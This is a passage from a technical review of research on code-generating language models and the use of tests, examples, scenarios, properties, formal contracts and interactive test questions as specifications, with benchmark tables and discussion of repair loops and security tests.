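The same team ran a cleaner comparison in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026). They gave each model every task under four prompts, with one attempt each. The first prompt had only the description and the function's interface. The second added a few inputs without outputs, the third gave those inputs with the correct outputs, and the fourth gave them with wrong outputs of the right type. The team repeated everything three times and scored the programs only on inputs that had not appeared in the prompt.

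They used five open models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from DeepSeek, with between 6.7 and 27 billion parameters. The results for 378 tasks from MBPP+ were as follows:

| Model | Description only | Inputs only | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 60.4% | 64.0% | 69.3% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 66.3% | 69.0% | 73.7% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.2% | 68.6% | 76.1% | 61.8% |
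| Qwen3.6-27B | 72.2% | 76.2% | 79.7% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.9% | 74.5% | 79.5% | 47.4% |

Tests with correct outputs raised MBPP scores by 7 to 10 points, even without a second attempt. The inputs alone account for 2 to 4 of those points. They show what the function's arguments look like and hint at what the task is about, but they don't show what the function should return. Adding the correct outputs raised scores by another 3.5 to 7.5 points, a clear gain for every model. Some of that gain may come from format, since an output also shows, for example, whether the function should return a list or a tuple.

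On HumanEval+, where the descriptions are fuller, only Qwen3.8 clearly benefited from the outputs. It scored 89.6% with the description alone, 91.1% with test inputs and 94.3% with correct outputs. The two smallest models did slightly worse with tests than without. On 175 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, no model showed a clear gain, and for some models tests helped in some runs and hurt in others. This is consistent with the small improvement on CodeChef. Tests in the prompt help when the description is vague, and MBPP's descriptions are unusually vague.

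Wrong expected outputs in the tests hurt the strongest models most. On MBPP+, the two 27B models scored about 23 points lower with wrong outputs than with no tests at all, while the scores of the two smallest models hardly changed. So the stronger models relied on the expected outputs even when they were wrong. The outputs were made wrong deliberately, and the reference solution failed every altered test, so the figures don't measure how often wrong tests cause trouble in practice.

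### The same inputs with different answers

A benchmark score doesn't show whether a model failed to infer the rule from the tests or inferred it but couldn't program it. To tell these apart, Liang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the expected outputs. Both prompts contain the description "Remove duplicates from a list" and the same inputs, such as `[3, 1, 3, 2]`. In one prompt, the expected output is `[3, 1, 2]`, which keeps the order of first appearance (rule A). In the other, it is `[1, 2, 3]`, which is in ascending order (rule B). The description allows both rules.

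The model writes a separate program for each prompt, and the researchers run both on new inputs. For `[4, 2, 4, 1]`, the first program should return `[4, 2, 1]` and the second `[1, 2, 4]`. The pair counts as a success, called a switch, only if each program follows its own rule on all of the roughly 30 to 40 new inputs. Both programs must succeed because a model that always kept the order of first appearance would do perfectly on the first prompt even if it ignored the tests.

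There were 20 such families of rules. In other families, for example, the two rules differed on whether to return the first or last of several tied maximum values, round a negative quotient down or towards zero, count overlapping matches in a string, or treat the links in a graph as one-way or two-way. Each family had six versions with different inputs, making 120 pairs. Every prompt had three tests, all on inputs for which the two rules give different answers.

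As a control, the models also received each rule in plain words. If a model can write a correct program from the stated rule but not from the tests, its programming ability isn't the obstacle.

| Model | Follows A with no tests | Follows A, given A's tests | Follows B, given B's tests | Follows B, stated in words | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 70.0% | 65.3% | 31.7% | 43.3% | 11.1% |
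| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.8% | 73.9% | 21.1% | 65.0% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.2% | 88.1% | 32.5% | 88.6% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 92.5% | 66.9% | 100% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.4% | 95.6% | 70.3% | 100% | 65.8% |

The models usually wrote rule A by default, so tests for A could change little. Tests for B often failed to overcome that default. The clearest evidence comes from the two 27B models, which implemented both rules on every pair in every run when the prompt stated them in words. When the prompt gave tests instead, each model failed to switch rules on more than a third of the pairs. DeepSeek-Coder couldn't reliably program the rules even from words, so its low score is weaker evidence of how it uses tests.

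The expected outputs had a large effect on the better models. Given only B's inputs, Qwen3.8 followed rule B 21.1% of the time, and adding the outputs raised this to 70.3%. But the effect varied widely across rules. Qwen3.8 switched every time for nine of the 20 families and never for three. With so few families, the rates are imprecise. The 95% interval for Qwen3.8 runs from 47.5% to 83.1%, and its lead over Qwen3.6 could easily be due to chance.

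A model that picked up a third rule from the three examples would also fail to switch, so a failure doesn't always mean that the model disregarded the tests. For both prompts in one version of the duplicates task, Qwen2.5 wrote `list(set(data))`, which removes duplicates but guarantees neither order. More often, in 65.0% of cases, it wrote rule A when the tests called for rule B. Running the tests would have exposed this mistake, because the two rules disagree on all three visible inputs.

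Liang and colleagues didn't run the tests before scoring, so the results measure what a model takes from reading them. A loop that runs the tests would catch many of these failures. They also switched off thinking, the mode in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, in the three models that offer it. A model that reasons can work through the three examples and notice that its usual solution doesn't fit. Because thinking was off and the models were small, 65.8% is a poor estimate for the best models of late 2026. The method should still apply to those models and could show whether the gap has closed.

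### Tests that catch faults and tests that guide

Testers normally judge a set of tests by how many faulty programs it catches, but a test that does well on this measure can be a poor choice for a prompt. For example, `dedup([1, 2, 2, 3]) == [1, 2, 3]` catches a program that returns the list unchanged, one that drops the last item, and one that keeps only the values that occur once. Because the input is already sorted, though, a model can't tell from this test which order the programmer wants.

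Liang and colleagues compared the two jobs on 180 tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For each task they collected faulty programs, nearly all made by changing one thing in the reference solution, such as an arithmetic operator or a loop bound. They then looked for the three tests that together caught the most of these programs and the three that caught the fewest, keeping the two sets about equal in total length. As a check, they ran both sets on separate programs with other kinds of faults. The strong sets caught 92.3% and the weak sets 62.0%.

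Models did not do measurably better with strong test sets in the prompt than with weak ones. With the strong sets, the five models scored between 0.6 points lower and 1.1 points higher. The experiment can't rule out a small advantage for strong tests, with an upper limit between 1.7 and 5.0 points depending on the model. Having three tests of any kind did seem to help, as models scored 4 to 7 points higher with the strong sets than with the description alone, though for two of the models this could be chance.

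One likely reason is that the faults were unlike those models tend to make. Models had written only four of the 1,236 programs in the second group. A test that catches a swapped comparison is little use to a model that wouldn't have made that mistake. The models were more likely to misread the task, and to avoid that they need a test whose input gives different answers under the plausible readings.

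The descriptions also left little for the tests to specify. In Piya and Sullivan's work with ChatGPT, where the tests were almost the whole specification, hand-written tests clearly worked better than generated ones.

### Examples without a description

Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, took the description away altogether in one of their conditions. They asked GPT-4o, in its August 2024 version, to solve 25 moderately difficult tasks from 200 examples, from a description, or from both. Each prompt ran 100 times, and a program had to pass all 200 examples and 2,000 further tests. GPT-4o solved 15 tasks at least once from examples, 13 from descriptions and 18 from both. The number of successes in 100 attempts shows how differently the two worked:

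| Task | Examples only | Description only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizz Buzz | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GCD | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Spin Words | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| Middle Character | 9 | 100 | 99 |
| Basement | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Mastermind | 38 | 0 | 80 |
| Shopping List | 1 | 0 | 53 |
| Coin Sums | 0 | 0 | 76 |

The Middle Character task is to return the middle character of a string, or the middle two if its length is even. This rule is simple, but GPT-4o worked it out from 200 examples only nine times. It nearly always recognised Fizz Buzz and GCD (greatest common divisor), which are stock programming exercises. Familiarity could explain this pattern, but the simplicity of the rules can't. An earlier comparison by some of the same researchers also found that, given only examples, GPT-4o did best on problems that are common online.

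On Coin Sums, by contrast, prompts with only the description or only the examples never produced a correct program, but prompts with both did so 76 times. The description probably conveyed the task, while the examples specified some detail that it left open, such as the form of the answer.

Giving the model more examples didn't reliably improve its results. When GPT-4o was given only examples, with no description of the task, its successes rose from 52 with 200 examples to 80 with 50 on Spin Words, and from 9 to 34 on Middle Character, though it solved one task fewer overall with the smaller sets. The researchers always included the edge cases before adding other examples, so edge cases made up a larger share of the smaller sets, and that share may matter as much as the number of examples.

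*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on a similar problem. A model starts with ten examples of a hidden Python function. It can ask for the function's output on inputs it chooses, up to 30 examples in total, and can twice submit a program to a testing tool that searches for an input on which the program is wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini did best of 18 models, recovering 52.7% of 1,114 functions. Adding the function's real name to the prompt, such as `is_palindrome`, helped models recover functions they couldn't recover from the examples, at least when they knew what the name usually stands for. With the names, o3-mini recovered 59.5%, GPT-4o gained 9 points, and Llama 3.2 3B rose from 4.8% to 11.0%.

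o3-mini's first program passed all ten examples in 67.6% of cases but correctly reproduced the hidden function in only 38.9%. About 43% of the programs that passed all ten examples were therefore wrong, almost exactly the share for GPT-4 on CodeChef. Some of these failures were technicalities. For example, one program for checking whether the items in a list are all different failed only because the hidden function raises an error on certain kinds of item and the program didn't.

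Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, set out what a learner should ideally do with examples. Before it sees any tests, the learner gives every program f a probability p(f), which is higher for more plausible programs. Each test then eliminates the programs that fail it. If f passes all the tests, its new probability is

**p(f | tests) = p(f) / Σ p(g)**

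where the sum covers every program g that passes them. Otherwise it is zero. Suppose a model gives 80% to keeping the order of first appearance, 15% to ascending order and 5% to everything else. One test with an ascending answer brings the 80% down to zero. If programs worth 1% from the last group also pass, ascending order now has 15/16, or about 94%. By this standard, Qwen2.5 should never have written rule A when it had tests for rule B.

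Chan and Cotterell get closer to the ideal by running code. They draw many programs from a model, discard those that fail any of the given examples, and group the rest by behaviour. They then ask for the correct output on the input that should best separate the groups, and stop once one group has more than half of the probability. They tested six open models with at most 32 billion parameters on the CodeARC functions, and for five of them this method beat letting the model choose its own inputs. Starting from ten examples, for instance, the method raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 29.9% to 41.5%.

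The models were badly overconfident, however. The group they gave the most probability at the start was the right one much less often than that probability implied. An overconfident model may settle on a wrong program before the examples have ruled it out. Choosing inputs to separate the groups made the search shorter than choosing them at random, but not clearly more accurate. Well-chosen tests may therefore help mostly by reducing how many are needed, which matters when a person has to work out every expected output.

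### Web applications specified by tests

*Tests as Prompt* is closer to how a programmer might really use tests as the main specification. Its benchmark, WebApp1K, consists of 1,000 tasks, each to write a small web application in React, a JavaScript framework. The prompt is little more than an instruction to write a file that passes two tests, one for an action that succeeds and one for the same action when the server reports an error. In one task, the first test types "Great post!" into a box labelled "Add a comment" and clicks Submit. It then checks that the page has contacted the server once and displays "Comment added successfully".

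Tests like these contain a good deal of English, so the model doesn't have to guess the code's purpose from values alone. Among the best models, OpenAI's o1-preview passed 95.2% of tasks in one attempt, DeepSeek-R1 92.7% and GPT-4o 88.5%. Each application was scored on the same tests that were in the prompt, so the scores don't show how the applications behave in cases the tests don't cover.

Weaker models often wrote working code that didn't match the tests. Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open model, passed only 30.2%. The benchmark's author then changed individual lines of the tests to accept different wording on the page, functions from an older version of React, and modules that weren't installed. With these changes, the same model's code passed 88.5%. This scoring is generous, and the tests don't indicate which version of React is in use. But the expected wording was in the prompt, so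 getting it wrong was a failure to use it. Such errors help separate a model's ability to use its prompt from its ability to program, much as the stated rules did for the 27B models.

Even the best models did worse with longer specifications. Merging two tasks into one, with four tests and about 1,000 tokens instead of 500, lowered every score. Some drop was inevitable because a model now had to get two features right. If the features were independent, the chance of getting both right would be the single-task score squared.

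| Model | One feature | Two features, if independent | Two features, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 95.2% | 90.6% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7% | 85.9% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 78.3% | 53.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.1% | 77.6% | 75.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost barely more than this calculation predicts, while the other three models lost 17 to 25 points more. Interference between two features on one page would explain part of the excess, but Claude faced the same interference.

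In one merged task, o1-preview had to build a page that combined two features it had built successfully on their own, adding comments and listing blog posts. It passed three of the four tests but left out the message "Internal Server Error", which the last test requires when the posts fail to load. The summary of its reasoning has no step about that error. *Tests as Prompt* calls this instruction loss and leaves open whether the model missed the requirement when it read the tests or dropped it later.

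## Tests compared with prose, scenarios, properties and formal contracts

A programmer can specify a program by writing tests, describing it in prose, giving a short scenario of someone using it, stating a property that every output must have, or writing a contract in formal logic and requiring a proof. These formats differ in what they leave open and in who can write and check them. They are hard to compare fairly because a specification in a more exact format usually also contains more information.

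### Sorting in five formats

The shortest specification for a function that sorts a list of whole numbers is a sentence of prose, "Sort a list of numbers." Anyone can write or check this sentence, but a machine can't run it. The sentence leaves open whether the order is ascending or descending, and whether the function returns a new list or rearranges the old one. A model will nearly always choose ascending order, because that is what most people mean.

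A unit test settles both questions:

```python
assert sort_numbers([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]
```

Whoever writes the test needs to know a little programming and the right answer for one input. A machine can run the test, and a pass rules out descending order and any function that doesn't return the sorted list. The test checks only that input, so `sorted(set(xs))` passes even though it drops repeated numbers.

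The same example can take the form of a scenario:

```gherkin
Given the list 3, 1, 2
When the user sorts it
Then the result is 1, 2, 3
```

Scenarios come from behaviour-driven development, an offshoot of test-driven development in which programmers and customers agree on examples in a language both can read. The Given-When-Then layout comes from Gherkin, a small language for writing scenarios. This scenario has the same input and output as the unit test, so it rules out the same programs and also accepts `sorted(set(xs))`. A customer can check it, but a machine can't run it until someone writes code that connects each line to the program. If the team then keeps running the scenarios, they can also document what the system currently does, according to *An Agent-Based Approach for Automating Behavior-Driven Development* (2026).

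A property is a rule that must hold for every input. In a property-based test, the programmer writes the rule and a tool generates inputs to try it on:

```python
@given(lists(integers()))
def test_sort(xs):
    result = sort_numbers(xs)
    # the numbers never decrease
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
    # no number is lost, added or changed
    assert Counter(result) == Counter(xs)
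```

Whoever writes a property test doesn't have to work out any expected outputs, but does need rules that determine them, and it is easy to forget one. *The Specification Spectrum* gives a property test for sorting that checks only the order, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass. The second assertion above rules that function out, and it also catches `sorted(set(xs))` once the tool tries a list with a repeated number. For whole numbers, the two rules together allow exactly one output per input. But the tool tries only a limited number of lists, so a program that fails only on lists of more than 10,000 numbers would probably pass.

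A formal contract expresses the same rules in logic. Its precondition states what the caller must supply, here a list xs of whole numbers. Its postcondition states what must be true of the result r:

**r[i] ≤ r[j] whenever 0 ≤ i < j < length(r)**

**count(v, r) = count(v, xs) for every whole number v**

A model given a contract must write a program and, in many systems, a proof that the program's result always satisfies the postcondition. Software such as Lean or Dafny then checks the proof. An accepted proof covers every possible list. However, few programmers can write such a contract, and few customers could check one. The contract also sets no limit on running time, so it accepts a program that tries every possible ordering until it finds a sorted one, which would take longer than a lifetime on a list of 30 numbers. And if the author forgets the contract's second line, a function that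 always returns an empty list can be proved correct.

Preconditions matter more for functions that have no sensible answer on some inputs. One example is a function that returns the largest number in a list, which *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (2025) uses to contrast examples with properties. An empty list has no largest number. A contract can exclude empty lists, while a few ordinary tests would leave the expected behavior unspecified.

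The unit test and the scenario contain the same example, and the property test and the contract contain the same rules. The rules give information that the example does not, so a study that compares a test with a property, or prose with a contract, usually changes both the format and the content. Piya and Sullivan came close to changing only the format when they described their tests in plain text. Liang and colleagues replaced three tests with rules stated in words. Those rules contained more information than the tests, which may partly explain why models followed them more often.

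### Scenarios for whole systems

In behaviour-driven development, as *Behaviour Driven Development Scenario Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, developers, testers and business staff discuss concrete examples of what the software should do before they write the scenarios. A model given only a one-sentence user story, such as "As a shopper, I want to save my basket", has no such discussion to draw on. It can rewrite the story in Given-When-Then form, which looks more exact, but it has to invent the details.

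Scenarios can also be used to check finished code. One variant of BDDCoder, a 2025 system from Liang's group, validates code using the natural-language scenarios, and another translates them into tests. In their survey, Liang and colleagues count these as different kinds of evidence. A model may judge that a program fits a scenario because of the same misreading that produced the program. Running a test independently shows what the program does, although the translation into a test can still be wrong.

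*LLM-Assisted Repository-Level Generation with Structured Spec-Driven Engineering* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared prose with scenarios on three complete systems of 12 to 29 classes each. (A class groups data with the functions that act on it.) Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, wrote the part of each system that carries out its rules. The models had one attempt per run, without feedback, and the researchers ran every condition ten times. They then checked the code with 119 to 134 hand-written tests per system.

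The models received either a prose specification or Gherkin scenarios. In most conditions they also received a description of the existing code that theirs had to work with. This was either a class model, which is a text version of a diagram of the classes and their relationships, or a list of the functions available. Claude passed the following shares of the tests with one of the two modelling tools in the study:

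| System | Prose only | Prose and class model | Scenarios and class model | Prose and function list | Scenarios and function list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symboleo | 0.0% | 79.9% | 99.1% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| CheECSEManager | 43.5% | 73.0% | 25.7% | 76.7% | 79.2% |
| MeetingGroups | 81.6% | 82.2% | 83.4% | 85.0% | 84.6% |

Feng and colleagues emphasize that the models did much better with structured specifications than with prose alone. But this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of format, because the class model and the function list add facts that the prose lacks. With prose alone, a model has to guess the names of the functions it should call.

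Prose and scenarios can be compared more fairly when both come with the same description of the code. The prose was meant to contain every essential requirement, so the two held roughly the same information. The pass rate with scenarios was 6.8% lower on average than with prose, though scenarios did better in 14 of the 30 combinations of model, system and modelling tool. Scenarios arguably had an advantage, since each test used to judge the code corresponded to one of them. The study didn't test scenarios alone, so it doesn't show how well they work without a description of the code.

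The types of error make even this comparison hard to interpret. Nearly half of all errors were calls to functions that don't exist, and another fifth were mismatched data types. Only 11.5% were failures to enforce one of the system's rules, the kind of mistake that a better description of behaviour could prevent. A model also tended to repeat one mistake throughout its code and fail many tests at once, which may help explain erratic results like the 25.7% for CheECSEManager. Feedback from an ordinary code checker would probably eliminate most of these errors and make the comparison a better test of prose against scenarios.

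### Properties in place of expected outputs

A model that writes its own tests may misunderstand the task and predict wrong outputs that agree with its wrong program. If it can instead state a property, such as "the numbers never decrease", it doesn't have to predict any outputs. *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system based on this idea, in which one agent writes and revises the program and another writes properties, tests the program against them and explains any violations.

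Their system's pass@1 was 23.1% to 37.3% higher, in relative terms, than that of established test-driven methods. If a test-driven method solved half the tasks, a relative gain of 23.1% would raise the score to about 62%, not 73%.

The experiment compares whole systems, so the gain may not come from the properties themselves. A property test runs the program on many more inputs than a few unit tests do, and the second agent's explanations give the first agent more information. *PGS*, which presents the same approach, emphasizes the quality of the feedback most. When a program breaks a property, the system looks for the simplest input that shows the fault and sends that to the model. The system fixed 1.4 to 1.6 times as many faulty programs as the strongest debugging methods in the comparison. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers would have to run the same inputs in both conditions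 and report failures in equal detail, as broken properties in one condition and wrong outputs in the other.

The evidence that properties catch mistakes example tests miss is cleaner, because researchers can apply both to the same finished programs. Holloway, Wang and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, did this with programs that GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for MBPP+ and HumanEval. Of the programs that passed the unit tests, between 2.8% and 15.3% failed a property test written by a model. Among MBPP+ programs that also passed the hidden tests, 3.6% to 7.4% still failed. *From Prompts to Properties* (2025) also found errors that unit tests had missed in programs written by StarCoder and CodeLlama, two older open models.

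A model can also write a wrong property, so someone has to examine a failure before concluding that the program is wrong. If a model misreads an ascending sort as descending, its property will reject every correct program. Properties remove the need to predict outputs, but the model still has to interpret the task correctly.

### Asking the user about one test at a time

In all these formats someone has to think of the important cases in advance. TiCoder, which Microsoft researchers and colleagues first described in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), instead has the model propose tests and the user judge them. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from MBPP in which the function should return true if a string "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore".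 It isn't clear whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. TiCoder asks the user whether the function should return true for that string. The user answers no, because only two sequences should count, and TiCoder discards every program that returns true for it.

The system works in five steps:

1. The model writes many programs and many tests from the prose request. In the large experiment below, it wrote 100 programs and 50 tests.
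2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly.
4. The user accepts the test, rejects it, or answers that the function has no defined result for that input. TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with an acceptance or rejection.
5. After a few questions, TiCoder ranks the remaining programs by how many of the generated tests they pass, and returns them with the approved tests.

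If a programs pass a test and b programs fail it, the test's score is

**min(a, b) / max(a, b)**

A test that 50 programs pass and 50 fail scores 1, and either answer from the user eliminates half of them. A test that 90 pass and 10 fail scores only 0.11, because the user would eliminate just ten programs by accepting it. If every test split the programs evenly, five answers would reduce 100 programs to about three. In a second version of the system, a user who rejects a test also supplies the correct output, which can eliminate more programs at once.

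### Fifteen programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues tested both versions on 15 programmers, some from Microsoft and some doctoral students. Each programmer did three MBPP tasks, with a different assistant for each. In each task, the programmer had to find the correct program among five, where the other four were faulty programs written by GPT-3.5. The first assistant showed all five programs. The second asked whether two tests were right, and the third asked for the correct outputs for the inputs in those tests. The second and third assistants then removed the programs that conflicted with the programmer's answers.

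| | No questions | Accept or reject tests | Supply outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

Programmers who accepted or rejected tests were correct about twice as often as those who got no questions. The other version's improvement in accuracy and the differences in time could be due to chance. Programmers reported clearly less mental load with both versions.

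The researchers chose tests that were certain to eliminate one or two of the faulty programs. Someone who answered correctly therefore had three or four programs left to compare, which made the task easier before they had read any code. In ordinary use, a model might not generate such useful tests. The programmers also couldn't edit the programs or change the request, so the study measures how well people check code, not how quickly they get working software.

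One task shows why supplying an output is riskier than judging one. The function should return the smallest non-negative integer missing from a sorted list, so for `[1, 2, 4, 6]` the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the answer 0 accepted it, but half of the programmers who had to supply the answer themselves gave 3, which removed the correct program from the candidates. However, Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the model had generated a test with that answer.

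### A reference program in place of the user

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder on a large scale by replacing the user with each task's reference solution. They used 427 MBPP tasks and all of HumanEval, and removed the examples from the HumanEval descriptions. The table shows how often TiCoder's top-ranked program was correct for three of the models, all from before 2025. The last column gives pass@100.

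| Model and benchmark | Single attempt | One accept/reject answer | Five accept/reject answers | One answer with output | Five answers with outputs | Any of 100 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k, MBPP | 67.1% | 81.6% | 83.7% | 84.8% | 85.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4-32k, HumanEval | 60.7% | 76.1% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.5% | 89.0% |
| text-davinci-003, MBPP | 49.2% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 77.0% | 83.8% | 86.9% |
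| CodeGen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 21.4% | 32.8% | 52.3% | 35.9% | 68.3% | 76.2% |

TiCoder picks from 100 existing programs rather than writing better ones, so the last column is the highest score it can reach. GPT-4 came within three points of that score on MBPP after one answer with an output, so the 100 usually included a correct program, and one well-chosen question was often enough to find it. Some of the first gain may have come from ranking the programs by the tests they pass, since the single attempt in the first column wasn't ranked that way.

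Supplying outputs always worked better than accepting or rejecting tests in this simulation. With real programmers the order was reversed, but the difference was not statistically significant. A reference program answers instantly and without error, while a person can make mistakes and might need an hour to work out a difficult output. The simulated scores are therefore an upper limit for TiCoder with real users, as Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge.

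They also compared TiCoder with simply putting tests in the prompt. GPT-4 was given all of HumanEval's validation tests, which were also used to judge its program, and solved 70.4% of tasks in a single attempt. TiCoder solved 76.1% with one accept/reject answer from the user. On MBPP the scores were nearly equal, at 80.9% and 81.6%. But TiCoder had 100 programs to choose from, while GPT-4 with the tests in its prompt had only one. When it had five attempts, GPT-4 produced at least one correct HumanEval program 87.0% of the time. So much of TiCoder's advantage probably came from running tests on many programs, and this comparison can't separate that from the value of the user's answer.

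*Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (Rosa, Moreno-Lumbreras and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study in which participants will write a structured specification, have a model turn it into tests, correct those tests, and then let the model write the function. The researchers will record every edit and how long it takes to get a function that passes. All participants will follow the same process, so the study should show how people correct tests, but not whether the process works better than an ordinary prose request.

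In *Test-Oriented Programming*, Melegati (2026) goes further and proposes that developers read only the tests, not the program. He tried this on a small command-line tool for storing bibliography entries, running GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash five times each. All ten runs produced a working tool without any edits to the program. In most runs, the models at first failed to write passing code because the tests contradicted each other, and the developer had to fix them. In two runs, the developer had to add comments to the tests before the model could pass them. The models also wrote so many tests that checking them became a burden, and the developer noticed some errors in the tests only when no program could pass. A customer might be able to check a few tests like TiCoder's, but reading a full suite takes a trained programmer.

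### Security

Example tests show well what a program should do with ordinary input, but security requirements mostly concern what it must never do, whatever input an attacker picks. Suppose a function should open files only from one folder, and a test checks that the name `../secret` can't reach a file outside it. A function that deletes every `../` from the name passes, but an attacker can send `....//secret`, which becomes `../secret` when the function deletes the `../` in the middle.

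*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much security tests help despite this weakness. Its framework, SecTDD, uses 31 Python tasks from three security benchmarks, CWEval, SALLM and CodeGuard+. Each task has visible and hidden tests, and both sets check that the program works and resists attack. The hidden tests use different inputs and attacks from the visible ones. A program counts as correct only if it passes all the hidden tests of both kinds, which rules out programs that are secure only because they do nothing.

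Four Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote programs from the prose requirement alone or from the requirement and all the visible tests, five times per task. The researchers ran nine combinations of model and benchmark, including these seven:

| Model | Benchmark | Prose only | Prose and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CWEval | 15.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | SALLM | 45.5% | 41.8% |
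| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | CodeGuard+ | 76.4% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | CWEval | 22.2% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SALLM | 60.0% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SALLM | 52.7% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | CodeGuard+ | 89.1% | 81.8% |

Tests improved the score in seven of the nine combinations, and the average gain was 19.3 points. The two declines were small. SALLM has 11 tasks, so a model wrote 55 programs per condition, and the drop from 45.5% to 41.8% amounts to two programs. The rise from 15.6% to 40.0% on CWEval amounts to 11 programs out of 45. With so few tasks, none of the study's comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

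Adding tests to the prompt lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's combined score on SALLM only slightly. More of its programs worked, but the share that resisted the attacks fell from 74.5% to 56.4%. Some of the programs it wrote from prose may have been secure only because they didn't work. If so, adding tests replaced broken programs with working but vulnerable ones. The combined score doesn't show this change because it counts both kinds as failures.

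SecTDD compares prose with prose plus tests, so it measures the value of the added information rather than of the test format. It also tried two further conditions on CWEval: only tests of ordinary behaviour, and a general reminder to write secure code. The ordinary tests raised all three models' scores, but by less than the full set of tests did, so the security tests seem to have contributed something of their own. The reminder raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's score from 28.9% to 44.4% but lowered Qwen3-32B's from 22.2% to 11.1%. This isn't a fair comparison of prose and tests either, because the reminder didn't describe any particular attack. A fair one would use prose that explains exactly what each security test checks.

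Adding tests to the prompt also made passing those tests weaker evidence that a program was secure. Of 465 programs written from prose alone, 213 passed all the visible tests, and 12 of those (6%) failed a hidden test. With the tests in the prompt, 389 passed all the visible tests, and 73 of those (19%) failed a hidden test. One program for checking web addresses passed every visible test but failed on addresses that contained user names, specially encoded punctuation or many subdomains.

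Returning test failures to the model repaired some programs. Liang and colleagues compared two repair methods, starting both from the same programs so that a lucky first attempt couldn't favour either one. Sending up to two failures at a time, with security failures first, repaired 80 faulty programs and broke none that had been correct. Sending all the raw error messages repaired 83 and broke three. Neither method helped against an attack that no visible test covered, because the model received no failure message about it.

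For this reason they recommend more varied tests before more rounds of repair. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many random or altered inputs, is one source of variety. The file example is also easy to state as a property: the function must never open a file outside the folder, whatever name it is given. A testing tool could check that rule on thousands of names, but purely random names would rarely look like `....//secret`, so someone who knows the usual tricks would have to build them into the tool.

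## The repair loop: what is fed back and what gets fixed

In a repair round, the model revises a failed program and the system tests it again. Repair loops generally raise scores, mostly in the first two or three rounds, but it is often unclear why. The error message may help the model find a bug, or it may reveal a requirement that the prompt left out. The model also gets another try, which would be enough to solve some tasks even without an error message.

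### One repair round

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, used about as simple a loop as possible:

1. Run the model's program on the tests, with a limit of 15 seconds per test.
2. If the program fails, record the type of error and Python's error message.
3. Write a prompt that contains the original task, the failed program and the error message, and ask for a corrected function.
4. Extract the code from the model's reply. The software strips out reasoning and formatting marks, and adds the function's first line if the model left it out.
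5. Run the revised program on the whole test suite, to catch regressions.
6. Stop if every test passes or the model has used all five attempts. Otherwise, start another round.

Arimbur's prompt contains only the latest program and its error, so a model can return to an approach that has already failed. The system in *AuXSpec* (2026), which writes formal specifications in the proof language Lean, also includes a summary of earlier attempts from the second round on. When a system revises a whole codebase, leftover changes from a failed revision can also cause problems, so the system in *ExecCritic* (2026) restores the original codebase before it applies each new revision. It runs the same tests every time and hides the official scoring from the agent.

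Extracting the code from a model's response can distort the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 73.2% of HumanEval on its first attempt, compared with 86.6% for the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Arimbur attributes this to reasoning text getting mixed up with the code. Switching on Qwen3 32B's thinking mode had the same effect. Its first-attempt score fell from 87.8% to 75.0% and its gain from repair rose from 4.9 points to 14.0, but its final score was still lower than with thinking off. Some of that larger gain came from fixing programs that the extraction software had garbled.

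### One failure at five levels of detail

Suppose the task is to return the second largest number in a list, and the model writes this:

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[-2]
```

The test `assert second_largest([7, 4, 7]) == 4` fails, because the function returns 7. A system can report this failure in several ways:

| Feedback | What the model receives |
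|---|---|
| Bare failure notice | The program failed a test. |
| Expected and observed values | For `[7, 4, 7]`, the function returned 7 instead of 4. |
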